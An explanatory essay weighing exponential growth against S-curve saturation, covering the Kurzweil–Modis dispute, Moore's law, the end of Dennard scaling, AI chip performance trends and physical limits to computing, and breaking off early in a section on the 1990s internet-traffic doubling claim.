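# Whether exponential growth in computing power, data and machine intelligence can continue

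## Exponential growth, S-curves and what the dispute is about

Several measures of technical progress have grown by repeated doubling. Transistors per chip did so for decades, internet traffic did so in its early years, and so has the computing power used to train companies' largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Repeated doubling quickly produces enormous values, and people disagree about how long it can continue. Some expect new technologies to sustain it, while others expect every such trend to flatten as it nears some limit. Both views rely on the same basic mathematics.

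### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its current size. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a bank account that grows at 1% a year. Each year's interest is 1% of the current balance, so the interest grows along with the balance. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. For slow growth, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so this account doubles in about 70 years.

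After *n* doublings, a quantity is 2ⁿ times its starting size. If it doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade and grows 2⁵ = 32-fold. If it grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, or twenty times in a decade, and grows 2²⁰-fold, or about a million-fold. Cutting the doubling time to a quarter therefore makes the ten-year result about 33,000 times larger. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown at roughly this faster pace. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put its doubling time at five to six months between 2010 and 2024.

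Each doubling also adds as much as all the growth before it. In an old story, an emperor agrees to pay for the invention of chess with one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board he owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. By the last square he owes 18 million trillion.

On an ordinary graph such a series looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upward. Forecasters therefore usually draw it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at *y*₀ and doubles every *T* years, then

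log *y* = log *y*₀ + (*t*/*T*) log 2

and this is the equation of a straight line in *t*. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the line starts to droop, growth has stopped being exponential, even though the quantity itself may still be rising. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has a good example. The internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million in the same time, and everyone did, as Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, recalls. On a logarithmic scale the two steps have the same height and the same slope.

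### The ceiling in the equation

An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The commonest form is the logistic curve, which obeys the equation

*y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

- *y* is the current level, and *y*′ is the speed at which it is growing.
- *k* is the growth rate at the very start, when the ceiling is still far away.
- *L* is the ceiling.
- (1 − *y*/*L*) is the share of the ceiling that is still unused.

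Without the bracket, the equation would be *y*′ = *ky*, which is plain exponential growth. The bracket makes growth depend on how much room remains as well as on how much has already happened. The physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis describes the law this way in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), and his standard example is a population of rabbits in a fenced field.

Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *k*(1 − *y*/*L*). When the quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so growth is still at 99% of its initial rate. A trend that began by doubling every two years, or growing 41.4% a year, would still be growing 40.9% a year at that point. Real data are too noisy to show that difference, which is why fitting an S-curve to early data works so badly. The table shows how slowly the bend becomes visible.

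| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | How far the pure exponential would be above the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 13% | 87% | 15% |
| 25% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The curve grows fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows after that. A trend that starts at 1% of the ceiling and doubles every two years at first reaches this point in about 13 years, or 6.6 of its original doubling times.

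Raising the ceiling on exponential growth tenfold delays reaching it by only about 3.3 doublings, since 2³·³ is about 10. That is less than seven years for a trend that doubles every two years, and about twenty months for one that grows fourfold a year. A limit far above the current level may therefore be only a few years away. But a limit that is close in time can still allow a lot of growth, since those 3.3 doublings are a tenfold increase.

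### What sets a ceiling

Physical limits come from the properties of matter. No part of a transistor can be smaller than an atom. Chips give off heat, which has to be removed. Light travels only about 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, so no signal inside a computer can travel further than that in a tick. Spending more money doesn't change these limits, though engineers can sometimes design around them.

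Growth reaches an economic limit when the next step is possible but costs more than buyers will pay. This can happen well before any physical limit, and the economic limit shifts with prices and sentiment. *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, an Axios news analysis from October 2025, lists disappointing revenues and disillusionment among the things that could stop AI's growth.

Growth can also exhaust a stock that nature or people supplied only once. Modis gives the example of American oil. An exponential fits cumulative US crude oil production very well from 1859 to 1951, but then the fit gets worse and worse. The two begin to diverge at about 20% of the ceiling of his logistic curve. When cumulative production follows a logistic curve, yearly output peaks at the halfway point and then falls, so an industry that depends on the stock declines where other industries would level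 off.

Most trends face several limits at once. The one that matters is the binding constraint, the scarce input that limits growth first.

### The case for continuation

Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve. Writing in 2001, he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, to end by 2019. But he claims that when engineers can't improve one method much further, they switch to another, which begins its own S-curve as the old one flattens. Together, these stacked S-curves look like one unbroken exponential.

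His main evidence is a plot of how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five technologies, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors to integrated circuits. Growth continued from one technology to the next and sped up. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote.

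He also offers a mechanism. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge makes better machines, so he takes *V* to be proportional to *W*. Better machines help engineers learn faster, so he takes *W*′, the rate at which *W* increases, to be proportional to *V*. Together these give *W*′ = *cW*, with *c* a constant, so both *W* and *V* grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, they grow faster than exponentially.

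This is the logistic equation without the bracket, and Kurzweil knows that he has to justify leaving it out. The usual objection is that growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent and multiply until the food is gone. He replies that technology draws on resources that do not run out in the same way: the tools that each stage provides for the next, and the variety of human ideas and market conditions. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit, but expects it to become an issue only "within a couple of centuries".

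The mechanism is plausible, but it does not establish that a successor technology will be ready each time, and the rest of the argument depends on that assumption. Five technologies in one field are a small sample, and Kurzweil chose both the field and the measure.

### The case for saturation

Modis answers that stacking S-curves does not remove the limit, because the small curves sit inside a larger S-curve, their envelope, which also saturates. He then tries to estimate how much growth is left. Kurzweil often refers to the "knee" of an exponential, the moment when it takes off. Modis points out that exponentials have no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. If "knee" instead means the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously, it came at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling in his three cases (American oil, transistors and world population).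 By that measure, a trend that has just begun to matter can grow at most 14-fold, or fewer than four doublings.

The point about envelopes seems right to me for any stack, however long. The estimate of how much growth remains is much weaker. It rests on three examples, one of which has already proved wrong, and on an analogy with seedlings, which are easily trampled until they reach a tenth of their full height. Modis predicted that transistor counts would rise no more than eightfold from their 2012 level. Doubling every two years from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 gives roughly 3 billion by 2012, which puts his ceiling somewhere near 27 billion. The Apple M1 Max has more than 50 billion, according to Smil's *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (2022).

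Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian environmental scientist, makes a different and stronger case for saturation, based on many kinds of growth records. In *Growth and civilisation*, the economist Diane Coyle says he argues throughout his book *Growth* that physics sets limits, so almost everything follows a logistic curve. In *An uncertain growth*, Curtis (2020) notes that sunflowers, the floor area of American houses and the spread of mobile phones share a pattern, though she adds that Smil also enjoys the exceptions.

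In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, Smil argues that microchips are a bad choice of trend for judging technology in general. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5% a year over the twentieth century, and that of indoor lighting by 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014. Most of the fundamentals of modern life improve by 1.5% to 3% a year, which means a doubling every 23 to 47 years. Intercontinental travel sped up greatly when jets replaced ocean liners, but cruising speeds have barely changed since 1958 because nothing faster has replaced the jet.

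Smil's figures are a reason to think it less likely that an arbitrary technology will grow as chips have, and the record of air travel shows that a stack of successive S-curves can end. But slow growth in corn does not show that fast growth in chips must stop.

### Why people guess too low

People are also bad at continuing an exponential in their heads. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants the first few values of an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Ninety percent gave estimates below half the correct value.

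The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one value per year, shows how large the error can be. Five years after the last value, it reaches 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, sum up the 1975 result in a formula: people treat a true yearly factor of e^*b* as if it were αe^(β*b*), with β at about 0.20 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. In this series *b* is 1, so the true factor is 2.72. With α set to 1, someone who reads the numbers multiplies by 1.22 each year and ends up at about 400, while someone who looks at the graph ends up at about 180.

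Seeing a longer series does not help people extrapolate exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, but changing how the growth is presented does. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated the spread of a disease. Those told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000, against a true value of 999,253. Those told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, gave a median of 256,000. Logarithmic graphs also help, bringing estimates close to the true value, according to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*.

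None of this favours Kurzweil over Modis. In these experiments the researcher fixes the rule of growth in advance, so a low answer is always wrong. Outside the laboratory, growth can slow, and if growth slows soon enough, a low forecast will be correct.

### Must it end, and does it end in time?

In much of their argument, the two camps confuse whether a trend must end with whether it will end before reaching a level that matters. Hardly anyone disputes that it must end, and even Kurzweil expects matter and energy to set a limit eventually. For AI, the open question is how many doublings will come before then, according to Axios.

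Suppose that a quantity doubles every two years and that something important happens when it reaches 100 times its present level. If growth is purely exponential, it reaches that level in 13.3 years. If growth follows an S-curve, the result depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 times the present level, the quantity gets there about four months later. Even with a ceiling of 200 times, only twice the level that matters, the delay is just two years. With a ceiling of 50 times, it never gets there. Knowing that growth follows an S-curve is therefore of little use in predicting when, or whether, it will reach a given level without an estimate of the ceiling.

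## Processors: transistor counts that kept doubling and speeds that stopped

A processor is a piece of silicon that carries tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the wires that connect them. The switches act in step with a clock, whose rate helps determine how fast the processor can run a program. Between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and Apple's M1 Max in 2021, the transistor count doubled 24.4 times, or once every 2.05 years. Clock rates rose about 4,000-fold over the same period, from 740,000 ticks a second to roughly 3 billion (3 gigahertz), but almost all of the increase came before 2004.

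### What Moore forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, used manufacturing costs to forecast how many components a chip would hold (Moore, 1965, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*). A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it holds, so the cost per component falls as engineers add more. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and eventually the wasted chips push the cost per component back up. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason why it should stop within ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

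Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He did check for obvious obstacles. Existing methods could place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch. He also concluded that such a chip wouldn't overheat, because a smaller circuit can run faster at the same power per unit area. That relationship held for about forty years.

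The forecast held up well. Ten years later, Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The doublings in the last column are calculated from his factors.

| Cause | Growth, 1959–1975 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Cleverer use of the area | about 100-fold | 6.6 |
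| All together | about 65,000-fold | 16 |

Moore expected engineers to run out of wasted space to fill between components. A new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already left almost none, and he thought cleverer design could raise component counts by another factor of four at most. Larger chips and finer lines alone had doubled the count 9.3 times in 16 years, or once every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

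Moore correctly predicted that the number of components on a chip would slow to doubling every two years, but the slowdown he expected by about 1980 came almost at once. Charge-coupled memories had failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, as Mollick (2006) recounts in a history of the law. As a result, chips in the late 1970s held fewer components than Moore had predicted.

Mollick is sceptical of Moore's law's reputation for accuracy. He argues that it is really several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. The 1965 version concerned the cheapest chip to make. By the early 1980s people applied the law to memory chips, the densest available, and left out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the trend line. A popular later version has performance doubling every eighteen months. Companies also used the law to set production goals, which made it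 partly self-fulfilling. Because the measure changed and the industry worked to meet a two-year doubling, the law's long record is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How chips stayed on the trend

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer, then etching away part of the surface to leave a layer of the circuit. If they shrink the pattern to 0.7 of its former width and height, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. For decades the industry did this about every two years and named each generation, or node, after a length on the chip. The industry still uses such names, but they no longer match any length on the chip. On a "3-nanometre" chip, the gate that switches a transistor on and off is more than 10 nanometres long.

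Light can't ordinarily print features much smaller than about half its wavelength. Manufacturers spent years using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to print features well below that limit, partly by printing a single layer in several exposures. Since 2019 they have also used extreme-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers.

Transistors also had to change shape. In the older flat design, the gate sat on top of the channel that carries current. As the channel got shorter, the gate controlled it less well, and current leaked through when the transistor was off. In 2011 Intel stood the channel on edge as a fin, so that the gate could cover three sides. In the newest design, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets that the gate surrounds completely. TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A processes, which both entered volume production in 2025, use this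 design. Intel also moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front.

These advances add much less density than a new generation used to. TSMC advertises about 15% more density for N2 than for N3E, an earlier process. Doubling density would take five steps of that size.

Growth in chip area, another of the causes Moore identified, has nearly ended too. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest AI chips are now close to the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, therefore joined two pieces of silicon into one processor in its Blackwell generation of 2024. This keeps the transistor count per processor rising, but each extra transistor now takes extra silicon.

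Stacking is the other way to add transistors without shrinking them. According to a 2023 article on the future of chips in the magazine Asterisk, placing the two types of transistor that a standard circuit needs on top of each other can double density, and memory makers already stack many layers, adding 30–50% more with each release. Stacking is harder for processors because they make much more heat than storage chips do, and that heat has to escape through the layers above and below.

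Whether Moore's law has already ended depends partly on whose chips one counts, because the world's best chip kept to the trend for longer than the typical one. Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* found that Intel's processors began to fall behind the trend around 2000 and were roughly 15-fold below it by 2018. Yet the Apple chip of 2021 has almost exactly as many transistors as doubling every two years from 1971 would predict. Intel had fallen behind its own schedule, while Apple combined several kinds of processor on one large chip made by TSMC.

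### What each doubling costs

A leading-edge chip factory now costs more than $20 billion. In 2024, TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three plants in Arizona. According to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the price of a factory doubles every four years. Rising sales have paid for this so far, but fewer and fewer companies can afford it. More than twenty firms made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make them in volume.

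Research has become more expensive as well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density has kept doubling about every two years, a roughly constant growth rate, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The productivity of each researcher must therefore have fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, gives the yearly decline as 6.8%. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the trend going. With the research staff of the early 1970s and today's productivity, one doubling would take about 36 years.

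The 18-fold figure may overstate the effort needed to increase density alone, because chip researchers also work on power consumption, reliability and new products. But even half that would be a steep rise in effort, which isn't visible in a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Kurzweil argues that better machines make further progress easier, but this effect has to outweigh the decline in progress per researcher. In chips, it hasn't been strong enough to sustain growth without many more researchers.

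Moore's original claim has done worst on cost per transistor. That cost stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre generation and has since risen to about its level around 2005, according to International Business Strategies consultancy estimates reproduced in Asterisk. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the weaker claim that cost has improved more slowly than Moore's law since 28 nanometres, and density since about 14 nanometres. The likely reason is that finer patterns need more manufacturing steps, and below 28 nanometres the price of a finished wafer rose about as fast as the number of transistors on it.

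Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If the consultancy's estimates are right, the law by this definition ended more than a decade ago. Customers kept buying denser chips because they were willing to pay more for lower energy use and more computing in one device.

### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors also made them faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974, and engineers call this relationship Dennard scaling.

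A transistor and the wire behind it store electric charge, as a capacitor does. Each time the circuit switches on and off again, it fills this capacitor and drains it, which uses energy equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Multiplying by the number of cycles per second gives the power:

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

- *C* is the capacitance, or how much charge the circuit stores per volt.
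- *V* is the supply voltage.
- *f* is the clock frequency.

If engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 of its former size, its area falls to 0.49 and the thickness of its insulating layer to 0.7. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by that thickness, so *C* falls to 0.7. Because the insulation is thinner, engineers also lower the voltage to 0.7, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. *V*² then falls to 0.49.

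The switching time is the charge that has to move, *CV*, divided by the current. The charge falls to 0.49 and the current to 0.7, so switching takes 0.7 as long, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Since each transistor also takes up half the area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, without extra cooling.

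All of this depends on the falling voltage. The next table shows one generation of shrinking with and without it.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per mm² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Power per mm²** | **1** | **2** | **1.4** |

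If voltage stays fixed and clock speeds keep rising, heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation of chips. Even if engineers keep the clock speed constant, it still rises by 40%, so a chip already at its cooling limit can't use all its new transistors at once. Designers call the idle part "dark silicon".

Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but it never turns off completely. Below the threshold, the current drops tenfold each time the gate voltage falls by a fixed amount. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, the electrons' thermal energy keeps that amount from being smaller than about 60 millivolts, and in practice it has been closer to 100. When engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. Lowering the threshold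 from 0.4 to 0.28 volts increases the leakage between 16-fold and 100-fold.

While threshold voltages were high, leakage was so small that it didn't matter if it grew this fast. By the mid-2000s, it accounted for a large share of the power a chip used. The gate's insulation had also become only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through that too. Supply voltages had by then fallen from 5 volts to a little over 1, and they have fallen by only a few tenths of a volt since.

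Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk. Hennessy and Patterson date the end of Dennard scaling slightly later, saying it slowed markedly in 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. Gains in energy efficiency shrank as the formula for energy per operation, *CV*², implies. Under Dennard scaling, that energy falls to about 0.35 of its previous value each generation, a 2.8-fold improvement. With the voltage fixed, it falls only to 0.7, a 1.4-fold improvement. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC, a supercomputing news site, gave the actual gains as 2.8-fold before the change and about 1.3-fold after it.

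### Single-processor performance

Faster clocks accounted for only part of the gain in speed. Designers also used the extra transistors to let processors work on several instructions at once, even though programmers had written them in sequence. Hennessy and Patterson chart the combined effect on standard test programs.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1986 | about 22% | 3.5 years |
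| 1986 to about 2003 | about 50% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | about 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | about 12% | 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | about 3% | 23 years |

From 2003 to 2018, these rates compound to about a ninefold improvement. If growth had stayed at 50% a year, the improvement would have been about 440-fold. Growth slowed in steps over those fifteen years, so someone looking at the data in 2008 would have seen a slower exponential and could easily have assumed that the new rate would last.

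Besides heat, wrong guesses contributed to the slowdown. A processor that works ahead has to guess which way the program will go at each branch, and it throws away the work when it guesses wrong. Hennessy and Patterson describe a typical design that has up to 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of which are branches. To waste no more than a tenth of its work, it would have to guess each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, and few programs are predictable enough for that. One Intel Core i7 wasted an average of 19% of all instructions. Using more transistors to guess further ahead therefore brought smaller gains in speed and wasted more energy.

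The figure for the last period deserves some caution because it covers three years in which Intel was stuck on one manufacturing generation, and the industry's best processors may have improved faster since. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, puts the rate for this era at 2–3% a year and concludes that customers can no longer get a faster processor just by waiting.

### Moving the growth elsewhere

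From about 2005, manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores at a moderate clock speed can do more work for the same heat than one core at a high speed. But a program gains only if its work can be split up. If a share *s* of the work has to run in sequence, then *n* cores speed it up by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a program that must run in sequence limits how much extra cores can speed it up. If that share is 1%, 64 cores run the program 39 times faster than one core, 1,000 cores run it 91 times faster, and the speedup stays below 100 times however many cores are added. For most everyday software, the sequential share is much larger than 1%.

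Neural networks are an exception because training or running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and nearly all of those multiplications are independent of one another. Graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia first built for drawing images, already had many small cores for this kind of work. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, which only multiply and add small tables. The transistors were no faster, but the new design had far more of them doing arithmetic. Each of the first Tensor Cores did 64 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle, while an ordinary core does one.

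Del Sozzo and colleagues took peak figures from the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed of 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
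| Price | 15% | 5 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2 years |

A 16-bit number takes half as much space as a 32-bit one, and neural networks can work with its lower precision. 16-bit speed has grown faster than the 50% a year that single processors averaged between 1986 and 2003, though Intel's desktop processors improved even faster at their peak in the late 1990s. As 16-bit speed has grown, chips have also become more expensive and used more power, especially at the top of the range. The price of each year's best chip rose 23% a year, and its power use rose 9% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

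Nvidia often presents a more flattering number, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, which people call Huang's law after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Halving the width of a number usually doubles the speed, so the narrower format accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from skipping zeros, which works only on suitable data. Without these the gain is about 125-fold, or 83% a year, and part of that comes from the one-time introduction of Tensor Cores. The width can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit.

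Nvidia also raised AI performance by taking transistors away from the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Its 2025 flagship, the B300, has so few 64-bit units that AMD's best chip of the same year is 63 times faster at this arithmetic. Nvidia can't repeat the gain once those units are gone.

In an August 2026 analysis, the research institute Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount spent on them, adjusting for inflation and numerical precision. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Blackwell chips took over. But the average rate was also 49% a year over the nine years between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300, which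 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* put the improvement at about 27% a year and argued that it was slowing from one Nvidia generation to the next, but the following generation sped it up again. The estimates differ partly because they depend on which chips researchers include and whether they count Tensor Cores.

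Performance per dollar can grow this fast even though transistors have stopped getting cheaper, mainly because designers get more useful arithmetic out of each transistor. It also depends on the seller's profit margin. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners little more than production cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would jump without any technical progress.

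Memory bandwidth doubles every 3.4 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.4 years, so the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth grows by about a third every year. Because a chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have arrived from memory, more and more tasks leave its arithmetic units waiting for data.

AI chips got around the limits of single-processor speed only for work that can run in parallel, and writing text is partly sequential. An AI model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on those before it. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a specialised chip for this task, gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters. A general-purpose chip takes 3.85 milliseconds per token, and about 1 millisecond of that would remain even with a smaller model. The chip spends that time running a long chain of small steps in order, which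 more parallel arithmetic barely shortens.

### How much physical room is left

The lowest known limit on the energy of computing comes from thermodynamics. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 or 1) become one. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release heat of at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In principle a computer that never erases anything could go lower, but nobody has built a practical one.

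Today's chips use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. The B300, for example, performs up to 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on 1,100 watts, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is 27 million times the limit for one bit.

Ordinary transistors cannot close most of this gap, though. A switch that used only the Landauer energy would constantly flip at random, because thermal motion carries about as much energy. The chance of such an error falls exponentially as the switching energy rises. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, would need about 63 *kT* per switching event, or 90 times the Landauer limit, to make less than one error a year. One operation also involves many switching events. If it takes 300, the 27-million-fold gap shrinks to about 1,000-fold, before counting any energy for wires.

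Sending two numbers along the wires across a chip now takes more power than a simple calculation with them, according to the online explainer *Dennard scaling*. Since the 45-nanometre generation of the late 2000s, the energy efficiency of arithmetic has improved by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, that of access to small on-chip memories by 1.3 to 2.4, and that of wires by less than 2, according to earlier work cited in *Exstill*. Under Dennard scaling, a single generation used to bring a 2.8-fold gain.

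In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated a limit to the energy efficiency of the standard kind of transistor circuit, based on the energy used by switching, wires and leakage. Their central estimate left room for about a 200-fold improvement over the chips of the time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per watt has grown by 55% a year among the best Nvidia chips of each year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit 12 years later, around 2035. They would reach it later still if gains slowed to match the much smaller progress in wires and on-chip memory.

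Transistors can also shrink only so far. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that a silicon gate shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres would no longer switch reliably, and a prediction by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's planning body, that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. Other materials could allow smaller transistors, and switches that use light can be far faster, but neither is close to replacing silicon. A team at Tsinghua University has reported a transistor with a gate of 0.34 nanometres, made from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but putting billions of them on a chip is much harder than making one in a laboratory. Switches that use light need channels hundreds of nanometres wide to guide it, so few of them fit on a chip.

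### Why forecasts of the end came too early

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulation broke down or current punched through the channel. They concluded that a square centimetre of silicon might hold up to 10 or 100 million transistors. The M1 Max has more than 10 billion per square centimetre. Their physics was sound for the transistor they analysed, but engineers later lowered the voltage, replaced the insulating material and changed the transistor's shape, and each change moved the limit. Moore made a related mistake in 1975, when he expected finer patterns to come from electron beams and X-rays. Manufacturers kept finding ways to print them with ultraviolet light. Modis's eightfold ceiling from 2012, which has already been exceeded, wasn't based on an analysis of any mechanism.

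In a more recent example, from 2023, Asterisk worked through a scenario in which memory bandwidth limits AI training. Ordinary memory had become 30 times faster in twenty years, so in this scenario computing power per training run could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and a model worthy of the name GPT-5 might not appear until 2040. The article presented this as a cautious bound and listed ways around it. Training compute has since kept growing about fivefold a year, or threefold every eight months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers used stacked memory, whose bandwidth has grown faster. They also increased the number of chips, which the calculation had held fixed, and each added chip brought its own memory.

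In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, and Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, took the opposite view, according to the encyclopedia entry on doc.surf. Huang had the better case if the law refers to cost per transistor, but Gelsinger did if it refers to transistor count. Both also had a commercial interest in their position, since Nvidia had just raised its prices and Intel was asking customers to trust its future manufacturing processes.

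Forecasts of clock speed, by contrast, were too optimistic. Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but the fastest version it sold ran at 3.8, and in May 2004 it cancelled the successor because of heat. Gelsinger, then one of Intel's senior engineers, had warned at a conference in 2001 that if the trend continued, chips would give off as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. Engineers found many ways to fit more transistors on a chip, but they could not keep lowering the voltage without causing more current to leak.

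## Internet traffic and stored data

Internet traffic doubled about once a year in the late 1990s. Most of the telecommunications industry believed it was doubling every 100 days, and companies that planned for that rate laid far more optical fibre than they could sell. Traffic has grown ever since, but by the mid-2020s its growth had fallen to between 10% and 20% a year. Unlike the slowdown in processors, which heat and cost caused, this one happened even though the fibre could carry much more.

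### The 100-day claim

The US government brought the claim to the public. In April 1998 *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a report for the Department of Commerce by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". It credited the estimate to UUNET, which ran one of the largest backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks. The Associated Press reported the estimate as the government's own finding. Others soon gave the doubling time as three or four months. According to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs, in *Internet growth*, the head of Level 3, a company that was laying fibre, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved supply could not catch up with demand.

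A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows 12.6-fold in a year. After three years it is nearly 2,000 times its starting size, while one that doubles every year is 8 times.

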